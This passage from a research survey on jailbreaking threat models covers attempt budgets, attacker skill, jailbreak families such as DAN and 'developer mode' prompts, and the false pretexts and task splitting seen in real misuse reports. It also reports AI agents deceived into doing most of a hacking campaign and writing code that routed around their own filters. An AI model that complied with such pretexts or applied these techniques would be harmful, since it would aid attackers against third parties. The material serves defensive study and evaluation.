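The observed counts were consistent with a Beta distribution in 9 of the 12 combinations. The tests used only one set of requests and no frontier models. The remaining errors were more often underestimates. The basic model also gives every request some chance of breaking, so its predictions always approach 100% as attempts increase, but a real product may refuse some requests every time. Feng and colleagues proposed a version that treats a share of requests as unbreakable, but did not test it.

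Zhang and colleagues tried a method of this kind with a simpler fitting procedure, and it failed to match their own data. It predicted 55% at 100 attempts on Llama 3.1 8B, where they had measured 67%. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely, and a single Beta distribution could not fit that pattern. This does not refute Feng and colleagues, because the formula above would have started from the measured 67%. But their method needs checking on each new combination of attack and defence.

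It also assumes that attempts are independent. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), who had proposed a similar approach in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, state that this assumption excludes jailbreaks that adapt to earlier responses.

### An adaptive search at 10, 50 and 100 attempts

The search by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, published in May 2026, is adaptive. One language model writes an invented conversation that leads up to the harmful request, and a judge scores the target's reply from 0 to 5. The scores and the judge's comments then guide the next attempt. A score of 4 means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could use, and 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could follow. The team ran up to 100 attempts on each of 50 requests:

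| Target | Score of 4 or 5 after 10 / 50 / 100 attempts | Score of 5 after 10 / 50 / 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 100% / 100% / 100% | 62% / 88% / 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% / 100% / 100% | 36% / 68% / 90% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% / 96% / 100% | 48% / 78% / 90% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 40% / 74% / 90% | 28% / 46% / 72% |

By the looser standard, Qwen3 8B got no weaker after 10 attempts and Llama 3.1 70B only slightly weaker, so limiting attempts would hardly protect either model. The gpt-oss models kept weakening up to 50 attempts, and Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that further attempts bring limited benefit. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their results for gpt-oss-120B, which lost another 16 percentage points between 50 and 100 attempts by the looser standard and 26 by the stricter one. By the stricter standard, every model kept weakening after 10 attempts.

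Differences in difficulty between requests matter here too. If all requests had been equally hard for gpt-oss-120B and the attempts independent, a 40% success rate after 10 attempts would imply 92% after 50. The search reached 74%, even though it could learn from its failures. The same judge guided the search and scored the results, so some of the later gains may come from answers that happened to suit that judge.

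### Reading success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Some developers now report prompt injection success rates at several budgets, often 1, 10 and 100 attempts. If the rate stays at 1% at all three budgets, the product has a few specific weaknesses that the developer can look for and fix, and limiting attempts won't help much. If it climbs from 1% to 60%, most attacks eventually get through, and the buyer is relying on monitoring and limits on attempts to stop them.

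Testing at a single budget can rank attacks in the wrong order. In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1 mini, random spelling changes did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt, but overtook it by the fifteenth and led 93% to 75% by 1,000 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues found a reversal on another model. An attack that rewrites the request beat a fictional-story template 64% to 32% when the rewriting attack had 25 attempts and the template had one. When each had five attempts, the template won 66% to 16%.

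*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that gives less credit to successes that took more queries. This score is convenient for ranking attacks, but a buyer who knows roughly how many attempts an attacker will get can learn more from the full curve of success rate against query budget, which Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing.

For a chat user who types jailbreaks by hand, the attack success rate at 10 attempts is probably a fair guide. For someone who runs a script or has several accounts, the rate at 100 or more attempts is more appropriate. A developer worried about a catastrophe has to count attempts across all users, which could run into the millions.

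To estimate how many agents will obey a planted web page, the buyer should multiply the one-attempt success rate by the number of visits. The success rate at 100 attempts is a poor substitute because it usually comes from tests where the attacker could change the text each time.

An attacker may get only one live attempt with a targeted email, but they can practise on their own account first. The one-attempt success rate for an average text then underestimates the risk, and the rate at 100 attempts overestimates it if it counts texts that worked once by luck. The risk depends on how often the attacker's best text works when delivered, which a developer can measure by resending the texts that succeeded in an adaptive search. If the best text works 30% of the time, as the resent Best-of-N prompts did on average, sending three emails gives the attacker a 66% chance of at least one success, but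 also gives the recipient three chances to notice.

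## Attacker skill: experts, copiers and automated attackers

How often an attacker's best text works depends on who wrote it, and the attacker may not have written it. In a threat model, skill means what an attacker can invent rather than copy.

A jailbreak may come from an expert who found a new method, a copier who reused it, or a language model used to search for one. An expert working alone can do limited damage, but if the expert publishes the method, thousands of copiers who couldn't have found it themselves can do far more. A copier with an automated attacker has a further advantage, because the software can look for a new jailbreak when the old one stops working.

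### Beginners against GPT-3.5

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5, now several generations old, to write a believable fake news story. Participants rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The team counted the 46 who chose 5 or less as novices and the other 46 as experts. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. Participants saw no examples of jailbreaks and could try as often as they liked. Annotators scored the model's replies from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer.

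The experts reached scores of 2 and 3 more often than the novices and had more successes in total. Some novices got only refusals, but many succeeded.

Most novices (39 of 46) and 11 of the experts began by asking for the story directly, and the model refused every time. Then 21 novices made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, which also failed. Novices made progress when they gave the model a pretext for complying. Some came up with pretexts already common on forums, and their versions were more varied than the experts'. Some also presented the request as a way to keep people safe, a pretext missing from the researchers' collection of 448 jailbreaks. Everyone who tried it got at least one detailed answer.

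Of the 46 experts, 41 imitated jailbreaks already in circulation, often keeping the same keywords and character names, so much of their expertise seems to have been knowing which ones to copy.

People with ChatGPT's help did not do significantly better at jailbreaking than people without it. Yu and colleagues conclude that attackers can manage without such help, but with only 46 people on each side, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Nine participants asked ChatGPT to write the whole jailbreak, and it refused. Asking for it in innocent-looking pieces worked better. One participant passed messages between ChatGPT and the target so that ChatGPT could improve the prompt after each reply. PAIR and similar attacks automate this loop.

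The study has two weaknesses as evidence about skill. Few participants rated themselves 8 or higher, so it provides little evidence about specialists. The request was also easy, since misinformation was one of the two categories most likely to get a detailed answer when the same team tested existing jailbreaks on three models.

### Experienced people against six automated attacks

Also in 2024, the data company Scale AI hired people who attack models for a living, most of whom had already tested at least three frontier models before release. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues gave them 240 harmful requests and four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Each attacker used an ordinary chat window and had 30 minutes per request, and up to three people tried the same request. Reviewers and a language model checked the successes.

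| Defence | People | Best single automated attack | All six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% in its developers' tests | Not tested |

The combined figure counts a request as answered if any of the six attacks succeeded. Cygnet looked safer than RR against automated attacks but did worse against human attackers, so a defence's score against one kind of attacker was a poor guide to its score against the other.

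Li and colleagues warn against treating the table as a direct comparison of people and automated attacks. The people cost far more than software, and they could hold a conversation, while each automated attack sent a single message. Having several turns probably mattered a great deal, because about 92% of the successful jailbreaks took more than one. The study had no novices, so it cannot show how much of the people's advantage came from skill and how much from conversation.

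The gap has since narrowed. In 2025, the automated attack by Nasr and colleagues beat Circuit Breakers, the defence based on RR, 100% of the time. Automated attackers can now also hold conversations, as Young's did. The 2024 result is best read as a warning about the automated attacks of the time.

A second experiment used a model from which researchers had tried to erase hazardous biological knowledge. In 240 hours of work, human testers recovered answers to about 22 of 43 questions, compared with 11 for the six automated attacks combined. Successful attempts took 20.5 minutes on average, but the testers worked about 11 hours for each question answered, so most of their time presumably went on failed attempts. The testers had no technical training in biosecurity, and Li and colleagues suspect that attackers may need to know the field to extract such technical material.

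An attacker may need subject knowledge as well as skill at jailbreaking, but the model can supply some of that knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a trial in which people without specialist training wrote plans for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those using frontier models as for those using only the internet. For example, if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the group using models would have. Someone with a feasible plan would still be far from completing the laboratory work successfully.

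### What students tried, and what worked

Professional testers may not attack the way other people do. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva 7B, a small Italian model. The nine tasks included eliciting biased answers, getting harmful information and extracting a secret word. The students held 1,364 conversations, of which 185 (13.6%) succeeded. The researchers then labelled the techniques in each one:

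| Technique | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made triggers from earlier research | 51 | 23.5% |
| Planting false or harmful material earlier in the conversation | 198 | 17.2% |
| Role play, fiction and innocent-looking settings | 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 14.4% |
| Overloading or distracting the model | 289 | 13.1% |
| Giving the model conflicting goals | 624 | 11.9% |
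| Claiming special privileges | 100 | 11.0% |
| Encoding or disguising the text | 139 | 9.4% |
| No technique, just the request | 110 | 6.4% |

The conversation counts add up to more than 1,364 because students often combined techniques. Role play and similar techniques appeared in about half of all conversations but worked only slightly more often than average. Students may have chosen them because they are familiar and easy to write.

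Copied attacks worked best. The ready-made triggers were strings that other researchers had found by automated search on other models, which the students only had to paste in. They succeeded in 12 of 51 conversations. "Do Anything Now", a famous family of role-play jailbreaks from the internet, succeeded in 7 of 22, or 32%. These samples are small, and the true rate for ready-made triggers could plausibly be from 14% to 37%. Minerva is also much weaker than a current commercial model, so the counts are better evidence of what people try than of what would work on a deployed product.

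A list of known techniques can help defenders too. Giarrusso and colleagues showed GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreaks and asked whether each was an attack. It recognised 65.9% of them without the list and 78.0% with it. The test included no harmless conversations, so it could not measure whether the list also caused more false alarms.

### How many hours an expert needs

Tricking a model into one bad answer is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across most of the requests a developer wants the model to refuse. By its 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The answers it got with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

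The time its experts needed varied enormously. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the institute's testing team, gives approximate times for three comparisons:

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, for different kinds of request | 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
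| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The first row shows a roughly fortyfold increase between generations, but the experts broke the earlier system with a method that was already public and had to develop a new one for the later system. Much of the increase may therefore be the difference between copying and inventing. That is still real progress, because a copier could have used the public method to break the earlier system in about the same time as the experts, while the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack on the later one.

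Davies acknowledges that hours are a rough measure. They don't include the team's years of practice, and the team has improved at attacking while companies have improved at defending. With the skills it had two years earlier, the team might have needed even longer against the newer system, or failed.

More capable models have not automatically become harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies deliberately spending on extra filters and on training against attacks. This would also explain the second row of the table, since companies have concentrated on biological misuse and left other categories less protected.

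In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. It reports that it broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who can use any of the four models has no reason to work for weeks on the harder two.

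People with the necessary skill can also earn money from it legally. The security company Gray Swan relaunched its public contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). That sum covers many discoveries, so it does not give the price of one jailbreak. Some AI companies also run their own bounty programmes, which pay people to report a bypass. A bounty does the most good when it reaches an expert who would otherwise have published or sold the method.

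### Language models as attackers

Yu and colleagues had already automated much of the work in 2024. They took 766 prompts that had failed in their user study and had one language model rewrite them while another rated the replies for harm. Within 100 rounds, 729 of the prompts (95%) got GPT-3.5 to write fake news. The 37 that still failed were short, simple requests from the start of people's sessions, and the rewriting had not added a story or other pretext to them. The test covered only one easy request on one old model, but it suggests that software could turn a beginner's failed prompts into successful ones.

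Newer automated attackers, such as those of Young and of Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, work against much stronger models. CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* also discusses attackers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises attacking and training makes it more likely to repeat what worked.

"Unskilled attacker" used to mean someone who could only paste in old jailbreaks. It should now include someone who can install a program and pay a few dollars to run it. An expert still has to write the program, but once it is public, copiers can use it to search for new jailbreaks as well as reuse old ones. Blocking a published jailbreak stops people who have only that text, but someone with the program can run it again to look for another.

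An automated attack needs a model that will help, and ChatGPT sometimes refused to help Yu and colleagues' participants. An attacker can avoid this problem by using an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Automated attacks also tend to send more messages than human attackers do. The 537 successful human jailbreaks that Li and colleagues published contain 2,912 prompts, or about five each. Young's automated attack made 333 queries for every success against GPT-OSS 120B. If a third of them went to the target, as they did across the whole experiment, the provider would have seen about 110. The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the targets were different and the human figure leaves out failed conversations. Even so, a skilled person can probably succeed with fewer suspicious messages, which matters when the provider bans accounts.

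Software also cannot give its user good judgement about the answer. A beginner can test malware by running it, but may have no safe way to check a chemical procedure for the model's mistakes.

### Does skill protect a system?

One argument for the safety of deployed models is that few people can find good jailbreaks. The counterargument is that once one person finds a jailbreak, others can copy it. Both are partly right, and a simple model shows when each applies.

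Suppose an expert needs T days to find a universal jailbreak and publishes it at once. The provider then takes P days to fix it, and the expert starts looking for another. Copiers have a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

P / (T + P).

Seven hours is about one working day. If T is 1 and P is 10, copiers can attack 91% of the time. Making the system ten times harder to break lowers that share to 50%. If the provider also fixes each jailbreak within a day, the share falls to 9%.

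If ten experts search independently and luck largely decides when each succeeds, one of them will find a jailbreak in about a tenth of the time a single expert would need. In the last case, T would drop from 10 days to 1 and copiers would be back at 50%. Difficulty protects a system well when few people are searching for jailbreaks and the provider responds quickly.

A fix for a jailbreak has to block more than its exact wording. Yu and colleagues changed the characters' names in one widely effective jailbreak, and it still worked almost as well. A copier can make such changes without understanding why the text works. For open-weight models there may be no fix, because the developer cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. P is then unlimited, and the first published jailbreak works for as long as anyone uses the model.

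Companies have started to consider copying when they rate jailbreaks. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a scoring system modelled on the one security engineers use for software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system considers how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do, how widely it applies and how easy it is to deploy. A method that anyone can paste should therefore rank above an equally powerful one that needs an expert every time.

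A developer can also delay a model's public release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how developers test them. He announced in the same November essay that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful use. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the explanation that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require."

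Four months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had been one of the two models that withstood the attacks in FAR.AI's test. The two facts are compatible because a filter strong enough for one model may be too weak for its successor. A more capable model can do more harm when misused, which gives skilled people a stronger reason to look for a jailbreak.

Withholding a model keeps it from both experts and copiers, but also from legitimate users. The protection lasts only until a comparable model with weaker safeguards is available elsewhere. In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The institute argues that even a temporary delay is useful because it gives defenders time to prepare before dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely available.

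## Jailbreaks people actually use

The students, professionals and volunteers in those studies attacked models because researchers had asked them to. To find out how people attack models without being asked, researchers can collect the prompts people post online, search the logs of public chatbots, or read AI companies' reports about accounts they have banned. None of these sources is a fair sample, because people may post prompts they never use, few serious criminals are likely to turn up in public chat logs, and companies can report only the offenders they catch.

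### Prompts that people post

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-collecting websites, or in public datasets. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The most active account shared 36 jailbreaks on Discord over 250 days.

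The team grouped prompts with similar wording and found 131 groups. They call these communities, though each is a family of similar texts, whoever posted them. About nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts and lasted 42 days on average. The other 11 lasted 208 days on average, with about 24 accounts sharing each:

| Group | How its prompts work |
|---|---|
| Basic | Tell the model to play DAN ("do anything now"), a character with no rules |
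| Advanced | Combine several tricks, such as cancelling earlier instructions, pretending that a developer mode is on, and ordering the model to invent an answer if it has none |
| Start Prompt | Set the model's behaviour with a special opening prompt |
| Guidelines | Discard the developer's rules and supply new ones |
| Opposite | Ask for two answers, one normal and one from a character who contradicts it |
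| Virtualization | Describe a simulated world and put the attack inside it |
| Fictional | Set the conversation in an invented story |
| Narrative | Require answers in the style of a narrative |
| Exception | Claim that this conversation is exempt from the usual ethical rules |
| Anarchy | Ask for unethical or amoral answers |
| Toxic | Require swearing in every sentence |

Most of these prompts work by changing who the model is supposed to be or which rules apply. The forbidden request can be stated plainly, so one template works for many requests. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of the ordinary prompts, but longer jailbreaks did not reliably work better.

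Shen and colleagues tested five jailbreak prompts from each of the 11 large groups, combining each prompt with 390 forbidden questions and asking every question five times. On GPT-3.5, the jailbreaks succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, and the most effective one succeeded 99.8% of the time. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

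The average overstates the jailbreaks' effect, because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak. OpenAI's policy at the time forbade political lobbying, but the model answered 97% of the lobbying questions when asked directly. The jailbreaks made a much bigger difference to questions about illegal activity. GPT-3.5 answered 5% of those when asked directly, 52% with an average jailbreak and all of them with the best one.

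These prompts soon stopped working well. On the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in November 2023, they succeeded only 10% of the time on average, while plain questions still succeeded about 42% of the time. With some of these templates, the model refused to add 1 and 1, which suggests that it was reacting to the template and ignoring the question. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard against known jailbreaks.

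The safeguard was easy to get around. The best of the 55 prompts succeeded 48% of the time on the new version, and random typos in 5% of the prompt's words raised this to 78%. The team also tested 129 prompts from the smaller groups, and three still worked more than 80% of the time. Two of the three came from Discord, where some users asked others not to repost jailbreaks in public so that OpenAI would not notice them. The Anarchy group took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. A public collection like this one can therefore miss jailbreaks that people keep private, and those may last longest.

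The collection also doesn't show how often anyone used a given prompt. Each prompt counts once, though thousands of people may have copied one while nobody tried another. It also misses people who got what they wanted by telling the model a simple lie, because they had no template to post.

### Tactics in ordinary chat logs

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a search for jailbreaks in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two large collections of real conversations with chatbots. Nobody had asked these users to attack anything. The researchers narrowed the logs down in several steps:

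1. They kept conversations with a single user message in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged either the message or the answer.
2. They sent each message to Tulu 2 7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept those that produced a harmful answer. This was meant to remove blunt requests that even a weakly protected model would refuse.
3. They read about 200 of the remaining 16,850 or so messages and listed 35 tactics.
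4. They had GPT-4 look for those tactics, and for new ones, in all the messages.

GPT-4 found 105,438 uses of a tactic, or about six per message. After the researchers merged tactics with similar definitions, 5,688 remained. Some had received little attention, such as putting a content warning in front of the harmful material, blaming the model for not complying, or presenting the request as a joke.

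The figure of 5,688 is probably too high. GPT-4 had been told to look for tactics, and it could easily have counted a style or character that the user simply wanted. The researchers also report finding far more kinds of tactic in the logs than in existing collections of jailbreak templates, including a set of 666 DAN prompts that contained 510 kinds. But there were about 25 times as many prompts from the logs as in the DAN set, and each contained slightly fewer tactics on average, so at least some of the extra variety must come from the larger sample.

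The first two filters also removed some real jailbreaks. The first keeps only single messages, so it leaves out people who work up to a request gradually, which is how the professionals hired by Scale AI got most of their successes. The second discards anything that failed on Tulu, even if it worked on the chatbot the user was talking to. It can also keep a plain request that Tulu happened to answer. The 7,873 messages left from LMSYS-Chat-1M are less than 1% of its million conversations, but for these reasons that figure is not an estimate of how common jailbreaking is.

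The tactics were still useful for attacking models. The researchers had a language model combine a few of them at random into new attacks, which got GPT-4 to answer 80% of 159 harmful requests. PAIR, the automated attack that keeps rewriting a request, did about as well at 79%. The mined tactics had a clearer advantage when an attack had to find several different ways to get the same answer. Across targets of one to five distinct successes per request, they averaged 60% and PAIR averaged 45%.

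### Do real jailbreaks have a ceiling?

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) uses a much larger set of logs to argue that the jailbreaks people write are hardly more complex than ordinary conversation and that there is a practical limit to how complex they get. If so, developers could aim for a lasting defence against human attackers instead of preparing for ever more complex attacks.

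The researchers combined six datasets with 2.2 million conversations, including LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat and data from two public contests at the hacker convention DEF CON. Software scored each side of a conversation for toxicity. The researchers counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the assistant scored above 0.5, as a failed one if only the user did, and as normal otherwise. This gave 36,288 successful jailbreaks and 73,941 failed ones.

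They then drew a sample of 103,981 conversations and applied 12 measures of complexity. These included length, variety of vocabulary, ease of reading, how far a program could compress the text, and how predictable a language model found it. For each measure they compared the three kinds of conversation in pairs, using Cliff's delta:

δ = P(a > b) − P(a < b),

where a and b are the scores of random messages from the two groups. A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, and a delta of 1 means that the first group always does.

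Most of the differences in the 36 comparisons were small. Only three were above 0.15 in size, all of them between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. The largest was 0.20, for length, which means that a random message from one group has about a 60% chance of being longer than a random message from the other. The average over all 36 comparisons was 0.016, but this alone is weak evidence that the groups are similar, because positive and negative differences cancel out.

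The more serious problem is that Creo and colleagues identify jailbreaks using toxicity scores, which mostly pick up offensive language. If a user politely asks how to culture a dangerous bacterium and the assistant politely explains, neither side is likely to score as toxic, so the conversation counts as normal. If a user swears at the assistant and asks for an insulting poem, and the assistant writes one, that counts as a successful jailbreak. They judged conversations by their outcome because intent is hard to measure, which is reasonable. But by using toxicity scores to do it, they may largely be comparing rude conversations with polite ones, and the polite group may include some of the most dangerous jailbreaks.

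The measures also describe only the text, not the idea behind it. A false claim like "I am testing my own company's network" is short and simple, but it can be an effective jailbreak.

Creo and colleagues' other argument for a ceiling is that none of the complexity scores followed a power law, a distribution in which extremely high values are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. They compared the power law with the exponential and lognormal distributions. Those have no maximum either, so ruling out a power law makes extreme values less likely but doesn't show that there is a limit.

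People who get crude or offensive answers out of chatbots mostly seem to do it in ordinary-looking language. In the WildChat data, the assistants' answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, while users' messages remained about as complex as before, so ordinary users did not respond to better safeguards by writing more elaborate messages. People who posted jailbreaks online apparently did, since Shen and colleagues found that posted jailbreaks grew longer over the same year, with peaks in the months when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. Creo and colleagues warn that researchers could change this pattern among ordinary users by publishing sophisticated attacks for others to copy.

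### False pretexts and divided tasks

People with a serious criminal or political purpose rarely post their conversations, so the best evidence about them comes from the companies whose models they use. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

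The operators got Claude to take part by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences. Their software divided the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and Claude did not identify their combined purpose. The campaign lasted long enough for Anthropic's monitoring to detect it.

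Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a simpler case from the same year. An attacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into, and Gemini declined. The attacker then claimed to be in a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in which people practise hacking on systems set up for the purpose, and Gemini gave useful help. According to Google, the attacker kept using this story for several weeks to get help with phishing and breaking into other systems.

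Stories like these are hard to filter out because they are often true. Real security testers and contestants ask the same questions as attackers, in the same words, and the model has no way to check who is asking. A developer who trained the model to refuse all such requests would lose many legitimate customers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes dozens of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable cases, so they do not represent typical misuse. In one, an Iranian operator was building malware and fake login pages to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but refused less consistently when the operator broke the work into ordinary-looking web development tasks and spread them over smaller sessions. A group in Yemen developing guided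 rockets also hid what its software was for and divided the work between sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all.

It is debatable whether dividing a task is a jailbreak. Claude would have refused the whole project, but nobody trained it to refuse to build a login page. Refusing every such request would make the model useless to web developers, so the provider has to notice when requests from different sessions, and possibly different accounts, are connected.

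Other operators negotiated after a refusal. A Turkish company building an election manipulation platform for use in Malaysia agreed on milder wording with Claude and carried on towards the same result. When Claude refused to produce a weekly report for a Chinese surveillance operation, the user asked again in a different way and got a document that named ten private citizens for the authorities to control. In the Central African Republic, a Russian operator wanted stories naming real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to stories based on anonymous sources. The operation continued, but the refusal did some good because the operator gave up the most dangerous part.

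### How often offenders need a jailbreak

Many offenders don't seem to need a jailbreak. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people and talked to at least 25,000 real ones within two weeks. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Claude stayed in character in effectively every conversation that Anthropic sampled. The company defrauded customers by telling them they were talking to humans and charging them for it, which Claude could not see from inside a conversation. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to write price enquiries and tender documents to get around European trade controls, and each request looked mundane.

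In other cases the purpose should have been easier to see. One person in Bangladesh ran a program that had Claude write invented political news in fixed batches, producing at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. The person rotated through 29 accounts to avoid detection. Anthropic mentions no refusals by Claude or attempts to trick it.

None of these reports gives the share of offenders who needed a jailbreak. Anthropic's September report describes nine influence operations and mentions refusals in only two, those in Malaysia and the Central African Republic. Anthropic may not have mentioned every refusal, and nine hand-picked cases are too few for a reliable rate. The cases do suggest that people can often get Claude to write propaganda without any special effort, perhaps because the work resembles ordinary journalism and marketing.

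Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified the accounts using a standard catalogue of what hackers do to their victims, and found that 560 had used Claude to develop malware and only 54 had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. These counts show what people wanted from Claude, but not how many of them had to trick it. The sample may also over-represent careless and prolific users, because the researchers chose accounts whose activities they could describe in detail.

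Whether someone needs a jailbreak probably depends heavily on the request. An operator who wants 50 social media posts is asking for something Claude does every day, but someone who wants help making a virus more dangerous will run into filters Anthropic built to block such requests, and will need either a good jailbreak or another model.

### Using a different model

Switching to a less restrictive model is often easier than jailbreaking. Shen and colleagues tested six models, including Dolly, an early open-weight model with very little safety training. Dolly answered 86% of the forbidden questions when asked directly and 87% with a jailbreak, so anyone satisfied with its answers did not need one.

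By 2026 some offenders had automated the switch between models. Anthropic investigated a platform that gave covert access to American models to virologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Some users were working on changes to the chikungunya virus that could help it spread and evade the immune system. Claude's filters blocked their requests, so the platform's developer added a fallback that sent biology questions to more permissive models. One of the developer's tests would fail if a question that Claude would normally reject was still sent to it. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer had described the job as fixing a model that refused too often.

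Filters can still help when they push people towards weaker models, which give them worse help. Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on bird flu in mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so all of the help came from Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models mostly provided clerical help with data analysis and study design, much less than a stronger model could have given. Anthropic is assessing its own safeguards here, but its reasoning is plausible.

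That difference can be small if another strong model has weaker safeguards. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, wanted to train its model on leading American models' answers to hacking problems. It first tried Claude Fable, but Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought their safeguards were weaker.

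People also combine models for reasons unrelated to refusals. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different models at different stages of an operation. No single company then sees the whole plan, which has much the same effect as dividing a task between sessions.

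In another case, a consultant in Mali used Claude to write a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The finished system could monitor about 25 million SIM cards, and it used a model on the agency's own machines to write reports on the people being watched. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the system kept running.

Some criminals still prefer a jailbroken commercial model. The seller of Xanthorox, a service on underground markets, claimed that it had its own model, but Google found that it relied on jailbroken commercial ones. A seller who could get equally good results from a free open-weight model would have little reason to jailbreak a commercial one. Customers of such a service don't have to write a jailbreak or even know that the service uses one.

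### Optimised strings in real misuse

Neither of Anthropic's two reports describes an offender using an optimised string like those GCG produces. The Google and OpenAI cases above don't involve one either, and none of the 11 large groups of prompts that Shen and colleagues found is built around one. This matches what Apruzzese and colleagues found when they searched for attackers who compute gradients against older machine learning systems.

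The case closest to an automated search had a different goal from the others, which was to extract Claude's full reasoning. Anthropic hides this reasoning from users, partly because competitors could train their own models on it. One AI company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to get it out. Nearly all of them failed, but the company used the few that worked in a much larger campaign. Anthropic's account suggests that the company tried many separate tricks rather than running a program that improves one string step by step.

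Commercial rivals may have more reason than most attackers to invest in searching for a working prompt, since they can use it millions of times. Google (2026) reported that private companies frequently tried to extract its models' abilities, but that it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models or AI products by the most capable hacking groups, which are often state-backed.

The absence of optimised strings is better evidence that attackers rarely use random-looking suffixes than that they rarely use fluent optimised text. Random-looking suffixes would stand out to an investigator reading a banned account's conversations, so if they were common, Anthropic would probably have found them. It might not have published them, though, since companies have good reason to keep working attacks secret. The newer automated attacks produce fluent text, which an investigator could easily mistake for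 something a person had typed.

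## Prompt injections found on the open web

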